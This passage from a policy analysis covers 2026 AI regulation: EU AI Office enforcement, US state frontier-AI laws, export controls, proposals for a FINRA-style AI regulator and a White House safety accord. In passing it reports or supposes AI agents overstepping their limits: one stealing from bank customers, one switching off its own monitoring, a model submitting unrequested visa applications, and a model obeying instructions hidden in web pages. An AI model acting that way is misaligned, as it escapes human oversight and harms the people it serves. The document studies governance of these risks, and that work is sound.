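For now, the AI Office has wide powers but few duties to enforce on these systems. Its new authority began on August 2, the same day as the AI Act's transparency rules, which also require companies to mark AI-generated content. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules were the main new duties to apply that day. Some practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, were already illegal.

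The postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover accuracy, testing and human oversight, will not begin before December 2027. Until then, the AI Office can inspect a developer that hides that its agent is software, but it cannot use those duties against one whose agent often misreads numbers. The separate rules for the most powerful models already apply but cover only systemic risks.

Another limit applies when a case involves both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. If a system is part of a very large search engine, officials are supposed to start with the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act requires. But *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* states that officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Recitals are not binding, but the amendment itself also allows the AI Office to use information it collects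 with its new powers only to enforce the AI Act.

This protects a company from having an answer it gave for one purpose used to punish it for another. But it also means the Commission could learn from ChatGPT's risk assessment that its agent misreads medical letters, and still have to ask OpenAI for the same evidence again before the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could use it.

### What the three decisions leave out

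| | Critical suppliers to British finance | ChatGPT as a search engine | The AI Office's exclusive authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Treasury decides that disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | A search engine has at least 45 million monthly EU users | One company or group builds both model and system, or the system is part of a very large platform or search engine |
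| **Supervisor** | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA | European Commission, with Ireland's media regulator | AI Office |
| **Main duties** | Keep services running, test them and report incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo audits and share data | Comply with the AI Act: mostly transparency and bans now, high-risk duties later |
| **Out of view** | Services to other sectors, and most errors that cause no disruption | Other companies' products, and possibly agent actions | Most customers, the excepted systems, and agents that other companies build on the model |

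The British and EU designations caused much less conflict than FSOC's. All four cloud companies promised to cooperate or expressed support when the Treasury announced its decision, whereas MetLife challenged its designation in court. One likely reason is that the new duties are cheaper than bank-style capital requirements. The 45 million threshold is also harder to dispute than a prediction of how an insurer's failure would spread, although the Commission still had to decide what kind of service it was counting.

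Using existing laws saved time, because the supervisors already had staff, procedures and powers. But each law limits its supervisor to the problem it was written for. If the French patient's agent misread her kidney result, the regulators of cloud services would have no outage to investigate, and the search engine rules might not cover the agent's actions. The AI Office would have authority over OpenAI, but the accuracy duty for high-risk systems would not yet apply, and an agent sold for general errands might never count as one.

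Officials could close some of these gaps without new legislation. The British Treasury could designate a frontier developer that many banks depend on, and the Commission could state that ChatGPT's agent functions are a related system. Either step would give supervisors more information about products already in use, but they still could not inspect a model that a developer in California was still training or using only for its own research.

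## American rules and proposals for frontier developers

California already requires the largest AI developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law. In 2026, the federal government relied on export controls, private requests and, from September, a voluntary accord.

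### What the three state laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sets two thresholds. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill the governor vetoed in 2024 used the same figure. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates include any company under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the revenue test by splitting into subsidiaries.

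Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers. Large developers must also:

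- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- explain in the framework how they test for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models and manage internal use;
- summarize their risk assessments when they release a model;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking its own rules. The law sets no minimum safety standard. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident faces no fine under it.

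New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended law requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days.

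The bigger difference is the supervisor, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. The office will administer the law and can write rules under it. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department gains authority over large AI developers in general, not only those in financial services.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Such an auditor would catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but not one that had never promised the test. The audits and safety frameworks become compulsory only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three laws already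 amount to a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else.

### Which developers the laws cover

Three hypothetical companies show how the triggers differ. The giant has trained several models using more than 10²⁶ operations each, earns $20 billion a year and spends $8 billion on AI research. The small firm has forty employees, $20 million in revenue and one very capable model. It spent $150 million last year, including $110 million on computing power to train that model. The deployer is an online retailer with $40 billion in revenue. It uses rented models to run shopping and payment agents for 30 million customers and has never trained a model.

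The table lists two other triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan set theirs at $1 billion a year in spending on frontier research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

| Company | California | New York | Illinois | $1 billion spending test | ARI's combined test |
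|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | All duties | All duties | All duties, with audits from 2028 | Covered | Covered |
| Small firm, if its model is above 10²⁶ | Basic duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Small firm, if its model is below 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deployer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

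The small firm's duties depend on how much computing power it used, not on what its model can do. New York's original bill would have been stricter. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes it as applying to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier training, which would have included the small firm if its model was above the computing-power threshold. The amended law bases the full duties on revenue, so the firm would have only the basic ones.

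A pure spending test works better for a laboratory that has $3 billion from investors but no product to sell. The laboratory would have only basic duties in all three states because it has no revenue, whereas the spending test would cover it in full.

None of the triggers covers the deployer. If the retailer adapted a rented model, SB 53 would count the computing power used in the original training toward the model's total, but the law seems to cover only companies that used that much computing power themselves. This gap matters less than the one for small developers, because consumer protection authorities can already investigate a retailer. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

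### Severe risks and ordinary mistakes

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

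This definition covers some of what agents do in use, such as an agent stealing $2 billion from bank customers on its own initiative. It does not cover the agent that read a kidney result of 58 as 28. Even if the same fault caused agents to stop sixty patients' medication and all of them became seriously ill, the definition probably would not apply, because a misreading is not help with a weapon, a crime or an escape.

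The duty to report incidents is a little broader, since a single injury triggers it if the developer has lost control of the model. But an agent that carries out its instructions badly is arguably still under control. State law therefore leaves most everyday mistakes by agents to sector regulators and the courts.

### Export controls and private requests

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release.

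Later that month, after Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department used a different power and imposed export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to other countries and, in some cases, to foreign nationals inside the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that the controls blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models and led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. An online service cannot easily tell which of its customers are foreign nationals, which may explain why Anthropic disabled the models instead of blocking only those customers.

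At the government's request, OpenAI made significant changes to a model called Sol before releasing it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes this as White House pressure similar to what Anthropic had faced. Informal negotiations had ended the restrictions on both companies by the end of July.

Both companies said the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. They also had no published standard to meet, and ARI complains that the administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to block releases. MetLife could sue when FSOC designated it, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review.

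Thomas believes the government had also concluded that improvising was not working. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, so they can keep a dangerous model from foreigners without requiring anyone to fix it for Americans. They also conflicted with the administration's aim of staying ahead of China. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive American models. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of models. Officials then sped up their work on clearer rules.

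### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for federal oversight in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also need annual audits, and Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

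Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, objects that the evaluation would have force only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. Khan also worries that Congress could override the state laws quickly, while there are still no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks, such as AI that speeds up its own development. California's working law might then disappear years before its replacement was ready. Congress could meet this serious objection by keeping state laws in force until CAISI proved that it could do the job.

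Khan points out that OpenAI defines safety narrowly, leaving out fraud, discrimination, privacy and harm to consumers. Existing authorities would therefore remain responsible for most of what could go wrong when an agent handles someone's insurance or savings. But the plan would give those authorities information they could use, because CAISI would examine a model together with its safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

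Anthropic proposed stronger powers eight days later. According to Khan, the proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Thomas adds that the proposal would use a combination of financial measures to determine which companies are covered.

Google proposed an industry body supervised by the government. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a similar plan in July, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised it.

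### How a self-regulatory organization would work

Google based its proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes and enforces binding rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar AI regulator that would also report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July.

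According to Claims Journal, Bessent's plan would let Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks help AI companies set safety standards. That would give banks influence over developers that hospitals would not have. The plan did not yet specify which tests to require, how to fund the regulator or exactly what the SEC would do.

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April and worked out many of the details. Membership would be compulsory for any American company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Companies that deploy downloadable models would answer directly to the supervising agency, which could keep a register of models that had passed its tests. Thomas would build that agency around CAISI because the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to test for cyber and biological threats.

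The supervisor, not the industry body, would set the membership threshold and could also designate individual companies that had plainly organized themselves to avoid it. If two companies with the same investors each did half of a training run to stay under 10²⁶ operations, the supervisor could make both of them members. It would have to prove evasion, which should be easier than proving what FSOC tried to prove about MetLife. But this power would not cover an honest small firm that stayed under the threshold because it had found a better training method. Thomas would deal with such firms later by replacing the compute threshold with a test of abilities.

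Examiners would check how each developer selects data, trains models and monitors them after release. Models for internal use would have to pass safety tests too. If examiners found that a developer's internal coding agent could switch off its own monitoring, and the developer disagreed, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. If they failed, a formal hearing would follow, and the developer could appeal to the organization's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The organization could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

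This process would be slow in an emergency. ARI's blueprint, which relies on government examiners instead, would let senior officials immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The blueprint would also have the government set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. None of the three state laws does this.

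### Capture and independence

Companies that pay for their own regulator may end up controlling it. Stout and the Council on Foreign Relations both compare this with credit-rating agencies. Thomas therefore proposes collecting the money from companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer has much influence over the budget. This helps less than it seems to, because Google both supplies computing power and develops frontier models.

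Thomas also wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board, as they do on FINRA's, which has 12 independent members and 10 from industry. New independent members would need majority support from both groups, so on a board like FINRA's, five industry members could block any candidate. The rule would produce board members whom the industry respects, but it would also let companies keep out their toughest critics.

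Political control is the other danger. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court gave the president much more power to dismiss the heads of federal agencies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that any AI regulator would therefore answer to the White House, since only the Federal Reserve is exempt. Thomas proposes an independent board whose members only the board could remove. But the supervising agency would approve the rules and budget and could veto new members, so a president who controlled the agency would have considerable influence over the board.

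Gadinis prefers an independent standards board with separate auditors, modeled on the bodies that write accounting rules. The accounting example is encouraging, but independence took 28 years. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee run by the profession. Since 2001, full-time board members have had to give up their ties to firms, and a foundation pays their salaries.

### Amodei's outline and Congress

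On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, list its main parts:

- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits;
- evaluators who work inside the laboratories;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one;
- government authority to block training or releases.

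The waiting period is unusual because it would apply even to a model that the company never released. It would address the internal risks that sector regulators cannot see, but would do little about mistakes by agents already on the market.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but companies with small custom models could not. This objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but it is weaker against one with thresholds like California's, which would not cover a company that adapts a small model for its own staff. A challenger about to cross the threshold would still face a heavy burden, which would benefit Anthropic.

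Congress had several options but had passed none by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in June. By September, according to Gadinis, Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in AI development until the government created a new cabinet agency.

### The White House accord

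On September 29, the White House chose a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

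A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October, and an agent's behavior prompted its first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Unwanted visa applications alone would fall far short of the harm that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, so the task force was already interested in a wider range of behavior than the state laws cover.

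The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
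| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The companies have pledged to have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. California's law could make some of the pledges enforceable, because the state can penalize a large developer for breaking its new internal standards if it writes them into its published safety framework.

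### Passing information to sector regulators

A sector regulator can act on a fault in a model only if someone tells it about the fault. The table compares how information would move under the main schemes.

| Scheme | Legal force | What it covers when agents are in use | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding now | Catastrophes and a few kinds of incident | State emergency office, which may forward some reports |
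| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same | An office inside the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with major duties from 2028 | Much the same | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Mainly cyber risks | Security agencies, the Treasury and infrastructure operators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whatever each company's controls cover | Auditors and company boards |
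| OpenAI's framework | Proposal | Severe risks | CAISI, with published findings |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Severe risks, including large-scale manipulation | Federal regulator, with a public annual summary |

SB 53 allows, but does not require, state officials to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to "appropriate state agencies" and the federal government. Officials must first consider trade secrets and security. If an agent escaped its developer's control and injured a hospital patient, for example, the state's health department might receive the report. The forwarding clause does not mention the quarterly summaries about internal use. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish an annual report on incidents without identifying the companies, so a bank supervisor could not tell from the report whether its banks used the model in question.

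New York's arrangement could work better for finance, because one department will supervise both banks and AI developers. If the AI office learned that a model followed instructions hidden in web pages, it could warn the department's bank examiners, as long as confidentiality rules allowed it. Medical and employment regulators would not have this advantage.

The June order also created a clearinghouse in which the Treasury and two security agencies work with companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities, according to CGTN (2026). The clearinghouse can warn people who can fix these vulnerabilities, but it covers only software flaws and depends on voluntary cooperation.

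A law could require whoever examines a developer to report any fault to the regulators of the sectors it affects. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that tests of frontier models will produce findings that are themselves national security assets, so officials might not be able to tell every bank supervisor how a model breaks into payment systems. They could easily share the finding that a model misreads two-digit numbers, but examiners who look only for catastrophic risks might never test for that.
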